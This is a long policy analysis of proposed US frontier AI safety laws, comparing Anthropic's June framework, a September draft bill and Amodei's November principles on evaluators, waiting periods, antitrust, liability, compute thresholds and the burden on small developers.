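Amodei gave the company's reasons in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that until 2025 nobody could tell what form the dangers of AI would take, so a detailed law would probably have missed them and it was enough to make developers publish their safety procedures. He thought Mythos Preview had shown that the risks were now real. He wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. It would have the power to block a model that failed its tests, and "protective measures against political favoritism".

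Anthropic (2026) published the details as a framework for legislators. The law would apply to a developer that met two conditions:

- It trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Because 10^25 FLOP costs only about $12 million to $14 million, the second condition, the spending test, mostly determines which developers are covered. It also covers well-funded laboratories without revenue, which California's test does not.

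Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the government about serious incidents within 15 days. Each would also have to engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the strongest models, and publish an opinion. Anthropic expected some companies to look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

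Anthropic offered a range of options for giving an agency the power to block a model. The agency could fine a developer, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. It could do so only if the developer had not produced the required documents, the evaluator was unsuitable or had too little time or access, or an assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. Lawmakers could bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, make it go to court, and require it to treat equally capable models alike. Anthropic had reason to want such limits, since the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" in February.

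### Two later versions

In October Politico obtained a 37-page draft bill, last edited on 29 September. The text never names Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), but an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). On 30 November Amodei set out principles for a much stronger law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

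| | June framework | September draft bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Above 10^25 FLOP, and also above $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Above 10^25 FLOP, with two tiers and a $500 million revenue test | Frontier AI companies |
| Evaluators | Independent of the developer, perhaps licensed and paid from a common fund | Certify themselves and register with the Commerce Department; developers may pay them | Government agencies or third parties they license, plus evaluators working inside each company |
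| What the government could stop | Releases and, in extreme cases, models already in use | A model's release or use, for 45 days at first | Releases, internal use and training |
| Grounds | A breach of the rules, or an assessment that finds a significant risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | An unacceptable risk to the public |
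| Who decides | An agency, perhaps through a court | A federal court in Washington | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| State laws | Congress may override them narrowly if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overrides state rules on frontier safety | States may go further in most areas |

Anthropic's September draft is the weakest of the three. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both bills rely on outside evaluators, but only the FRONTIER Act controls who may act as one. To block a model under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to convince a court that owed no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm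 that blocking the model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

Calvin's objection is only partly right, because the department would have to allege a risk of mass harm before it could go to court. The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle, because a judge might not consider the danger imminent if a model could help someone build a pathogen within two years. A 45-day suspension would also do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

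The case for involving a judge is stronger than the draft's critics acknowledged. In June the Commerce Department shut off Fable 5 with a letter that did not explain why. The draft would have required officials to meet a published threshold and go to court before acting against a company. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. The draft's wording doesn't show whether that is fair, because a company that officials had treated arbitrarily would want a judge, and so would a company that hoped nobody could stop it.

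The clause on state law is harder to defend. In June, Anthropic told Congress not to override state laws unless the federal regime matched the framework's strongest measures. The draft overrode laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in exchange for evaluators who certified themselves. According to Hashim, it also stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act did not do. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act limited its override to three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A time limit forces Congress to reconsider whether the federal rules are good enough.

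Anthropic quickly backed away from the draft bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, as saying that congressional offices had asked to see the June ideas as a bill and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. He conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough". In December Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that his staff had gone beyond their task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). Even so, the draft is evidence of what the company's lobbyists were willing to offer Congress. It is closer to the weak rules that Wei and colleagues' experts feared than to the entry barriers in Stigler's theory.

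### Who would have to comply

David Sacks made the opposite complaint, that the draft would cover too many companies. In a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces, he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks made his career as a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists own stakes in the start-ups he was defending.

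According to Rijo, the draft treats anyone who trains a model above 10^25 FLOP as a frontier developer, while California's threshold is ten times higher. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning". Read literally, this could make a start-up a frontier developer if it spent $50,000 adapting an open model that had taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The EU avoids this by generally treating a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

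The complaint that a firm wants to use regulation against newcomers does not hold for the June framework, which would exempt a start-up with little revenue and modest spending however much compute it used. The framework would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and a few others.

If a dollar bought 30 per cent more computing each year, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $6 million by the end of 2029. Almost everyone who trained a large model would then meet the compute condition, so the revenue and spending tests would decide who was covered. The revenue threshold rises with inflation but not with the industry's growth. A company that earns $65 million from AI today and doubles its revenue every year would cross it in 2029. It would no longer be small by then, but compliance would still take a larger share of its revenue than of Anthropic's.

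Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria every year, with advice from industry, academics and civil society. This could keep the threshold in the right place, but it would also give the largest companies a yearly opportunity to argue about which rivals the criteria should cover.

Sacks's question about the frontier is not quite the right test of the compute line either, because some models stay dangerous after better ones appear. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2029 would perform like one trained with about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP today. It might be far behind the best models of 2029, but if it could guide someone through making a virus, it would still be dangerous. A model that finds software flaws matters less once defenders have used stronger models to repair them. A fixed compute line therefore makes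 more sense for biology than for hacking, and a single line won't suit both.

### Who would write the tests

The evaluators would have more influence than the compute line over which models reach the public. Under the September draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model. Each evaluator would set its own standards, and the laboratories would choose and pay the evaluators. The draft forbade making payment depend on the result, but an evaluator that gave a harsh verdict could still lose next year's contract. Banks had the same power over the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expected evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits". The clause limiting the department would help every laboratory that wanted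 an easy test, including Anthropic's rivals.

The June framework handles this better, with its common fund and random assignment, but it gives Anthropic a subtler advantage. Anthropic wanted to require safety frameworks, system cards (documents describing a model's tests and abilities) and regular risk reports. It already published all three, so the law would cost it little, while a competitor without them would have to hire people to produce them. A former congressional staffer described this tactic to Wei and colleagues. The requirements are general, though, so a rival could meet them with its own methods. The advantage would become serious if an agency adopted Anthropic's tests as the national standard.

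In November Amodei proposed giving the power to the government instead, which would test models itself or license the testers. He also wanted evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee, as bank supervisors have. The evaluator METR had agreed in October to assess Anthropic along these lines. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) supports embedded evaluators, although Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, disagrees with Amodei on much else.

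The White House had meanwhile started a voluntary version. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. This gives the six companies, but not smaller developers, a chance to influence what the auditors look for. The accord at least puts no legal duty on smaller developers, though customers may come to expect audits from them too.

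### What a waiting period does to the leader

Amodei's most unusual proposal is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could make the period much longer. The proposal addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do the research that produces better models. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

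An example with invented numbers illustrates the burden on a developer. Suppose it finishes a better model every 180 days. Its research runs at twice its unaided speed with the newest model and 1.5 times its unaided speed with the previous one.

| Waiting period | Research per cycle, in days of unaided work | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | none |
| 14 days | 353 | 2 per cent |
| 60 days | 330 | 8 per cent |
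| 90 days | 315 | 12.5 per cent |

Under the rule, the developer could still sell the new model in the meantime, so it would lose research speed but no revenue. The effect on competition depends on what a regulator compares the new model with. If the comparison is with the best model from any company, only the leader waits. A follower that reaches the same level three months later can use its own model at once, and it gains on the leader in every cycle. If the comparison is with the developer's own previous model, everyone waits and the distance between companies stays about the same, so the leader would prefer this reading.

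Companies the law doesn't cover would gain on either reading. Lifland's median estimate, from a wide range, is that a wait of 60 to 90 days on every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If Chinese developers are about six months behind and lost no time themselves, their gap would shrink by a third. Amodei wants export controls on chips to offset this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the three chip bills Amodei named, which would also restrain Anthropic's foreign competitors.

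Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The waiting period is weak evidence of this, because it restricts the company with the best model most, and Anthropic had the best model on sale. The power to stop training is better evidence. Amodei wanted the government to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, thinks this comes close to a licence to train. The leading companies have spent years building the safety and security teams that such a rule would require, while a newcomer with an equally capable model would need them before its first sale. That would be a barrier to entry, but a reasonable one if the model is as dangerous as Amodei believes.

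Amodei considered a cap on the computing power that companies use for research, but rejected it in November. In his essay, he argues for capability levels because they reward companies for making models safer. Lifland's group prefers the cap, which outsiders could check as easily as a compute threshold. Parekh, who writes for investors, notes that a cap would directly reduce demand for chips, while capability levels would not. A cap would also bind the largest buyers of computing first, including Anthropic. That may also have influenced Amodei's choice, though his essay does not mention it.

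Anthropic's own conduct gives some indication of how much it will slow down. On 30 November it promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, and said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. By the example above, a 14-day wait reduces a cycle's research by 2 per cent. Lifland estimates that the training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by two or three days. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, thought the offer hopelessly small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models might lead to the dangerous stage, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

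Anthropic had gone public that month, and its share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Shares move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not think the company had given up much. Amodei could fairly answer that a long wait by one company mostly helps its competitors, which is why a law should require all of them to wait. Employees of the leading companies had made the same argument in *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement. It had 1,386 signatures and asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI research. Many of those people own shares or options that a slowdown could make less valuable.

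Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published their own, calling for shared limits on the power of superintelligent AI. They disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. Parekh observes that they gave the government no role and named no waiting period. Outsiders can't enforce such a limit, and OpenAI can drop it whenever a rival pulls ahead.

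### An agreement between competitors

Companies could also slow down by agreement, without a new regulator. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. The difficulty is antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they offer and covers agreements about innovation as well as price. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled.

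An exemption for AI developers would therefore remove a long-standing protection for customers. Three or four companies could decide together how fast their products improved, and each could save billions on training. Like any cartel, they would have a reason to keep outsiders from disrupting the arrangement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

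Unlike the carmakers, who were delaying a safety device, the AI companies would be making time for safety work. A court or regulator could check that they were doing so if the exemption covered only published safety terms, excluded prices and customers, let any developer join, and ended on a fixed date. It would still be hard to know whether companies had delayed out of caution or because delay suited them.

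A waiting period set by statute avoids the antitrust problem because the companies would need no agreement with each other. Antitrust law also lets competitors lobby together for such a statute. The Supreme Court settled this in 1961, in a case about railways that had campaigned for laws against the trucking industry, a rivalry that Stigler studied ten years later. An antitrust court could therefore punish AI companies for a private pact to slow down, but not for persuading Congress to impose the same terms on everyone. Only legislators can judge whether those terms are good. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, but any bill they pass will need President Trump's signature.

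## How to write safety rules that do not protect incumbents

Whether a safety rule protects large firms depends mostly on how legislators draft it: which developers it covers, who can stop a model, who runs the tests and when the rule ends. Each option prevents some abuse but reduces safety, adds expense or causes delay. Other areas of law have already tried several of the better options.

### Published criteria or classified ones

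The voluntary American AI review of 2026 relied on a classified hacking test and an unpublished framework. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised the White House's June order for rejecting compulsory licences, but warned that a review built on classified benchmarks "can grow teeth later" (quoted in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, 2026). Officials could use it to press developers about lawful content or to delay defensive tools, and only the best-funded companies could withstand the delay.

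The current test questions have to stay secret, but little else does. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A testing agency can likewise publish its methods, its passing score and the questions it has retired. The agency then has to keep writing new questions, which is expensive.

A safety rule should use a criterion that outsiders can apply, such as whether a model took control of a test network without human help. Publishing a number is not enough if officials can reinterpret what it measures. China's chatbot standard requires 90 per cent of answers to be acceptable, but the regulator decides what is acceptable.

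### Which developers the rule covers

Most proposals select developers by the compute, revenue or spending behind their models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, has drafted a statute with one threshold set at 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year.

| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The EU's 10^25 FLOP | Strong models that took little compute |
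| Revenue | California's $500 million for heavier duties | Rich laboratories with nothing to sell |
| Research spending | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause, at $1 billion a year | Dangerous models from smaller firms |
| Users | Ball's 25 million | Dangerous models with few users |
| Capability | A test that follows a compute filter, as Arnold and Bernardo suggest | Abilities that nobody tested for |

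A user threshold suits harms that grow with the audience, such as mass manipulation. It suits biological weapons badly, since one customer is enough.

Basing rules on a model's capabilities comes closest to what legislators care about, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, a company has a reason not to look for one. Somebody other than the developer therefore has to run the test. A company's spending is easier to check, and they expect courts to handle companies that split their budget among subsidiaries, a problem banking and labour law already deal with.

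The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill, combines a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with financial ones. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a "large" developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months. A "very large" one has $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Tiers like these let a growing company take on duties gradually. However, the text published by Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), includes security and evaluation in AI spending, so a company moves closer to the threshold by being careful. Excluding those two items would remove the problem, though some companies would relabel other spending to qualify.

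Legislators can also exempt a whole class of developers and say what would end the exemption. Arnold and Bernardo suggest this for open-source models. Officials could restrict such models only after showing that the models materially increase a specific risk, that lighter measures would not work, and that the restriction goes no further than necessary.

### Updates and expiry dates

An official who can move a threshold has power over every company near it. The FRONTIER Act limits this power by letting the responsible official raise the thresholds by rule (Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026) but not lower them. According to PolicyRisk, reviews must happen at least every two years, and changes take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

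If an agency can raise a compute threshold but not lower it, it can't bring in hundreds of small developers without a vote, but it also can't extend the rules to small training runs that become dangerous. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given ability falls to an eighth in two years. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP when the bill passed would take about 1.25 × 10^25 by the first review two years later, and the official could only raise the threshold further above it.

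Anthropic's June framework pairs its yearly review with "procedural, judicial, and structural" safeguards against too much discretion. California's SB 53 has a state department recommend new definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them and may not act. The worst choice is to freeze the rules and also override state laws. Nat Purser of the auditing group AVERI, quoted by Hashim, criticised Anthropic's September draft bill for this.

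A narrower power would largely avoid both problems. The agency could raise the threshold freely but lower it only for models that a published test had shown to be dangerous.

Expiry dates work more slowly than their supporters hope. England's Licensing Act lapsed in 1695 when the Commons declined to renew it, but Parliament had renewed it before. Congress set parts of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law of 2001, to expire in 2005, then repeatedly extended some of them, and the last lapsed in March 2020. Each renewal also gives lobbyists a date to prepare for. An expiry date suits the power to block an AI model, which officials can abuse, better than the duty to report incidents, which gives officials useful information.

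### Agency orders or court enforcement

In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 with an unexplained letter. Anthropic's September draft bill went to the other extreme by leaving the decision to a federal court. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model and required the danger to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. OpenAI's June plan proposed less than either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a release.

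American law has a procedure between these extremes. Maryland once required cinemas to get a censor's approval before showing a film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court accepted advance review only if the censor had to go to court promptly, carried the burden of proof and could delay the film only briefly in the meantime.

An AI law could work the same way. The agency could stop a model at once, but its order would lapse after ten days unless a judge confirmed it. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Under this rule, Commerce would have had to show a judge its evidence by 22 June, in a closed hearing if the evidence was secret, and explain why a better classifier would not have been enough.

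The drawback is that judges know little about AI and would sometimes release a model that the agency was right to stop. An order is also nearly useless once a developer has published a model's weights. For open-weight models, the hearing would have to come before publication, so developers would need to give notice, perhaps 30 days ahead. This would be a burden, though a lighter one than a licence, because they could publish if the agency did not respond.

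### How to pay and assign evaluators

Evaluators appear to be more honest when the companies they examine neither choose nor pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a two-year experiment there, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Auditors hired in the usual way tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The randomly assigned auditors reported far more honestly, and the plants they visited later polluted less.

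Anthropic's June framework comes closest to this design, with its rating and assignment system and an optional common fund. The FRONTIER Act licenses evaluators, which keeps out unqualified ones but doesn't by itself stop developers from choosing friendly ones. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, David Sacks, who opposes most of what Anthropic wants, told Bloomberg that audit standards were a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies.

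Random assignment works only if there are enough evaluators to choose from, and few organisations can test a frontier model. The Institute for Security and Technology says that most of what such a system needs has yet to be built, and that policymakers would have to do most of that work. According to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder, Anthropic would give developers six months from the start of the rules to hire an evaluator, which is little time to establish a new profession. The risk of a catastrophe is also harder to measure than pollution, so two honest evaluators could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

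A common fund can also make the cost of testing fairer. If every covered developer paid 0.1 per cent of its AI revenue, a company with $60 million in AI revenue would contribute $60,000 and one with $800 million would contribute $800,000 for the same test.

### Equal rules for the state's own use

The EU exempts military AI from its AI Act, and the American memorandum of June 2026 told agencies to get the strongest models without delay. Under equal treatment, an agency would put its models through the same tests as a company and keep the same records of use. The results would go to an inspector or a legislative committee with security clearance, so a spy agency would not have to publish its methods. These rules would make it harder for officials to keep for themselves an ability they had judged too dangerous for everyone else. They would also slow some urgent operations, so the law would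 need an emergency exception that requires a report afterwards.

Most of the argument about government AI has concerned particular uses, such as autonomous weapons or intelligence processing. That argument grew after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which Judge Rita Lin granted the company a preliminary injunction on 26 March. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* takes its title from the Senate's power over treaties and senior appointments. A rule modelled on that power would require someone outside the executive to approve each major deployment. Legislators would not have to foresee every use, but a Congress controlled by the president's party might approve whatever he asked for.

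### Licensing or liability

Sacks prefers liability lawsuits to licences because he thinks liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies. In September 2026, after Amodei asked for an antitrust exemption so that companies could slow down together, Sacks replied that they were free to slow down on their own. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told them to stop asking for either a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" or an approval process that would supersede product liability. He also said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that public fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

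Sacks had allies on the left. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, had written that AI companies were liable for their products and could face civil or even criminal cases, and Sacks said he agreed. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

Liability has advantages for newcomers. No official has to approve a model, so none can block it to please a rival or punish a critic. A start-up whose product hurts nobody pays little. Companies usually know more about their own models than an agency does, and the risk of paying damages gives them a reason to use that knowledge.

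The EU's new product liability directive applies from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects even if they took reasonable care. A court can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence or the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The EU also kept the AI Act, so its companies face both regulation and liability, although Constantin presents the directive as Europe making Sacks's choice.

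The directive doesn't cover much of what worried governments in 2026. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of private data. A hospital could not sue under it if an AI-assisted hacker shut down its network. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that the threat of a lawsuit gives a company too little reason to be careful if it could not pay for the harm or would probably escape being sued. Suppose a company worth $10 billion sells a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. But the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million, and liability gives it a hundredth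 of the incentive it should have.

An American court can do little to a Beijing start-up with no assets in the United States, and less to an anonymous person who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model. If someone used an AI model to make a virus, investigators might never learn which one.

Compulsory insurance can partly close the gap. Since 1957 American law has required nuclear operators to carry private insurance, and it now makes all of them share the cost of a large accident, up to roughly $16 billion. If AI companies had to carry insurance, insurers would inspect them and charge careless ones more. But nobody has data on AI catastrophes, so insurers might refuse to cover a new company at any price, which would have the same effect as denying it a licence. In the same LawAI comments to California, Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold say insurance should complement clear liability,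 not replace it. They also warn against creating safe harbours, which excuse companies from liability if they follow certain procedures, before anyone knows which precautions work.

This supports Sacks on one point, that passing an inspection should not give a company immunity from lawsuits. Crash victims can sue the maker of an aircraft that the Federal Aviation Administration certified, and there is no obvious reason to treat AI companies more leniently. His case is good for ordinary harms, but when a product could cause more harm than any company could pay for, somebody has to check it before release.

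### Keeping capabilities in public hands

A model that is too dangerous to sell freely can still reach more people than a few chosen partners. Nobody published the criteria for choosing the first users of GPT-5.6. A fairer system of staged access would publish its conditions. Applicants would have to prove their identity, be responsible for a network or piece of software, and agree to have their use recorded. The developer would have to answer within a few days, give a reason for any refusal and allow an appeal. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program could then qualify on the same terms as a bank. Access would widen on a fixed date unless officials justified a delay.

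Open criteria would let in some impostors, and thieves would want the records because they would describe flaws that defenders had not yet repaired. Advance approval would also matter, since Hugging Face had no time to apply for special access during an attack. Amodei's June proposals similarly recommend that governments and companies develop safeguards together so that they can share hacking abilities broadly for defence.

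The same proposals include protections that work regardless of which company or country built the model and whether its weights are open. Companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders for dangerous sequences, monitoring would detect new outbreaks early, and governments would stockpile protective equipment and replace obsolete software in power stations and hospitals. These measures cost public money, and screening has fixed costs that would fall hardest on small DNA suppliers. Amodei concedes that the equivalent measures for AI systems that escape control are less developed.

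Ball and Ramakrishnan reach a similar view by different reasoning. If models well behind the frontier became able to help with biological weapons, governments might try to control who possessed those models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such control would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They admit they have no very good answer, but they think massive spending on resilience is amply justified.

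Public computing would help people who can't afford to rent much computing power. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024 that gives researchers time on government and donated machines, and California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. At $2 an hour each, renting a thousand H100 chips for a year would cost $17.5 million and provide about 1.3 × 10^25 useful FLOP, enough for one training run just above the European threshold. The money would go further if researchers used it to test and adapt existing models, which takes far less compute. A committee that allocates the time has the same discretion as a licensing office, so it also needs published criteria, or a lottery among qualified applicants.

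Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, requires any government restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. American courts apply a similar test to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The act also requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls.

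The test is a good one, and the June directive on Fable 5 would probably have failed it, because a better classifier was enough. But a state law can't bind the federal government, which imposed that directive, and Montana's legislature can repeal its own statute. So the act protects mainly against a government that was not trying to restrict AI. The same wording in a federal licensing law would do more because it would bind the agency with the power to block models.

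### Three firms under the same rules

Three invented companies illustrate which firms the main rules cover. Firm A trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and earns $60 million a year. Firm B uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP and earns $800 million. Firm C earns $5 million and distills Firm B's model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute used to generate the training examples. Its model is about as capable as Firm B's. All three are American and also sell closed models in Europe. Only Firm B has spent more than $1 billion on AI over the past three years.

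The training costs assume H100 chips at $2 an hour. The last row assumes that meeting a full set of duties, with documents, tests, an evaluator and security staff, costs a firm of any size $6 million a year.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the training run | $42 million | $278 million | $7 million |
| EU AI Act | Full duties | Full duties | Documentation and a copyright policy |
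| California SB 53 | Not covered | Heaviest duties | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Yearly audit | Not covered |
| Anthropic's June framework | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| US review, as reported | Depends on a secret test | Probably covered | Depends on a secret test |
| Full duties as a share of revenue | 10 per cent | 0.75 per cent | 120 per cent |

The EU treats Firm A much like Firm B, although Firm A earns less than a tenth as much. Its fines also weigh more heavily on Firm A. Because the maximum never falls below €15 million, Firm A risks about a quarter of a year's revenue, compared with about 3 per cent for Firm B. The American rules and proposals spare Firm A by design.

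None of the compute-based rules requires Firm C to do safety testing, though its model is as dangerous as Firm B's. The European Commission could designate the model as a systemic risk, but only if it found out about it. California's definition, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, counts compute from both the original training run and later fine-tuning, but Firm C's total is still a twentieth of the threshold. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which Firm C's did. But the act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, so Firm C would have been exempt.

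The secret American review might do better than the published laws because it is based on what a model can do, regardless of the amount of compute. But Firm C can decline to take part, officials may never hear of the firm, and the test covers hacking but not biology. The reported exemption for open-weight models would also have let Firm C avoid review by publishing its weights, at least before officials moved to narrow the exemption.

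No legislature can exempt every small firm and also test every dangerous model. Exempting Firm C would let it sell, untested, a model that may help someone attack a hospital. But complying with the full duties would cost Firm C more than it earns, and it would probably close or sell itself to a company like Firm B.

People who want the rules to cover every dangerous model, whoever made it, reply that the developer's revenue makes no difference to the victims. A small drug company must prove that its drug is safe, just as a large one must. Small developers may even be riskier, because they have less to lose in a lawsuit and fewer staff to protect the weights against theft. Özcan and colleagues give a 2025 example of the effect of uneven standards. Anthropic warned that its Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of helping with biological and similar weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights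 of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks, though such benchmarks don't measure help with weapons.

An exemption can also weaken the firms that are not exempt. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it argued that without compulsory disclosure, laboratories would have growing reasons to cut back their safety programmes to compete. A cheap rival with no duties creates the same pressure. In July 2026 Amodei asked for tests of all sufficiently capable models, but Anthropic's June framework would exempt Firm C.

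The reply is convincing about testing but less so about the other duties. A government could test for dangerous abilities itself, fund the tests with a levy on revenue, and impose the heavier requirements only on models that proved dangerous. Under the 0.1 per cent levy, Firm C would pay $5,000. But officials would still have to know that Firm C existed. They could ask Firm B to report customers who seemed to be copying its model, or ask cloud companies to report anyone renting several million dollars' worth of chips. Either would mean watching many innocent customers, and Kapoor and Narayanan warned in 2023 that enforcing a licence would lead to this kind of surveillance.
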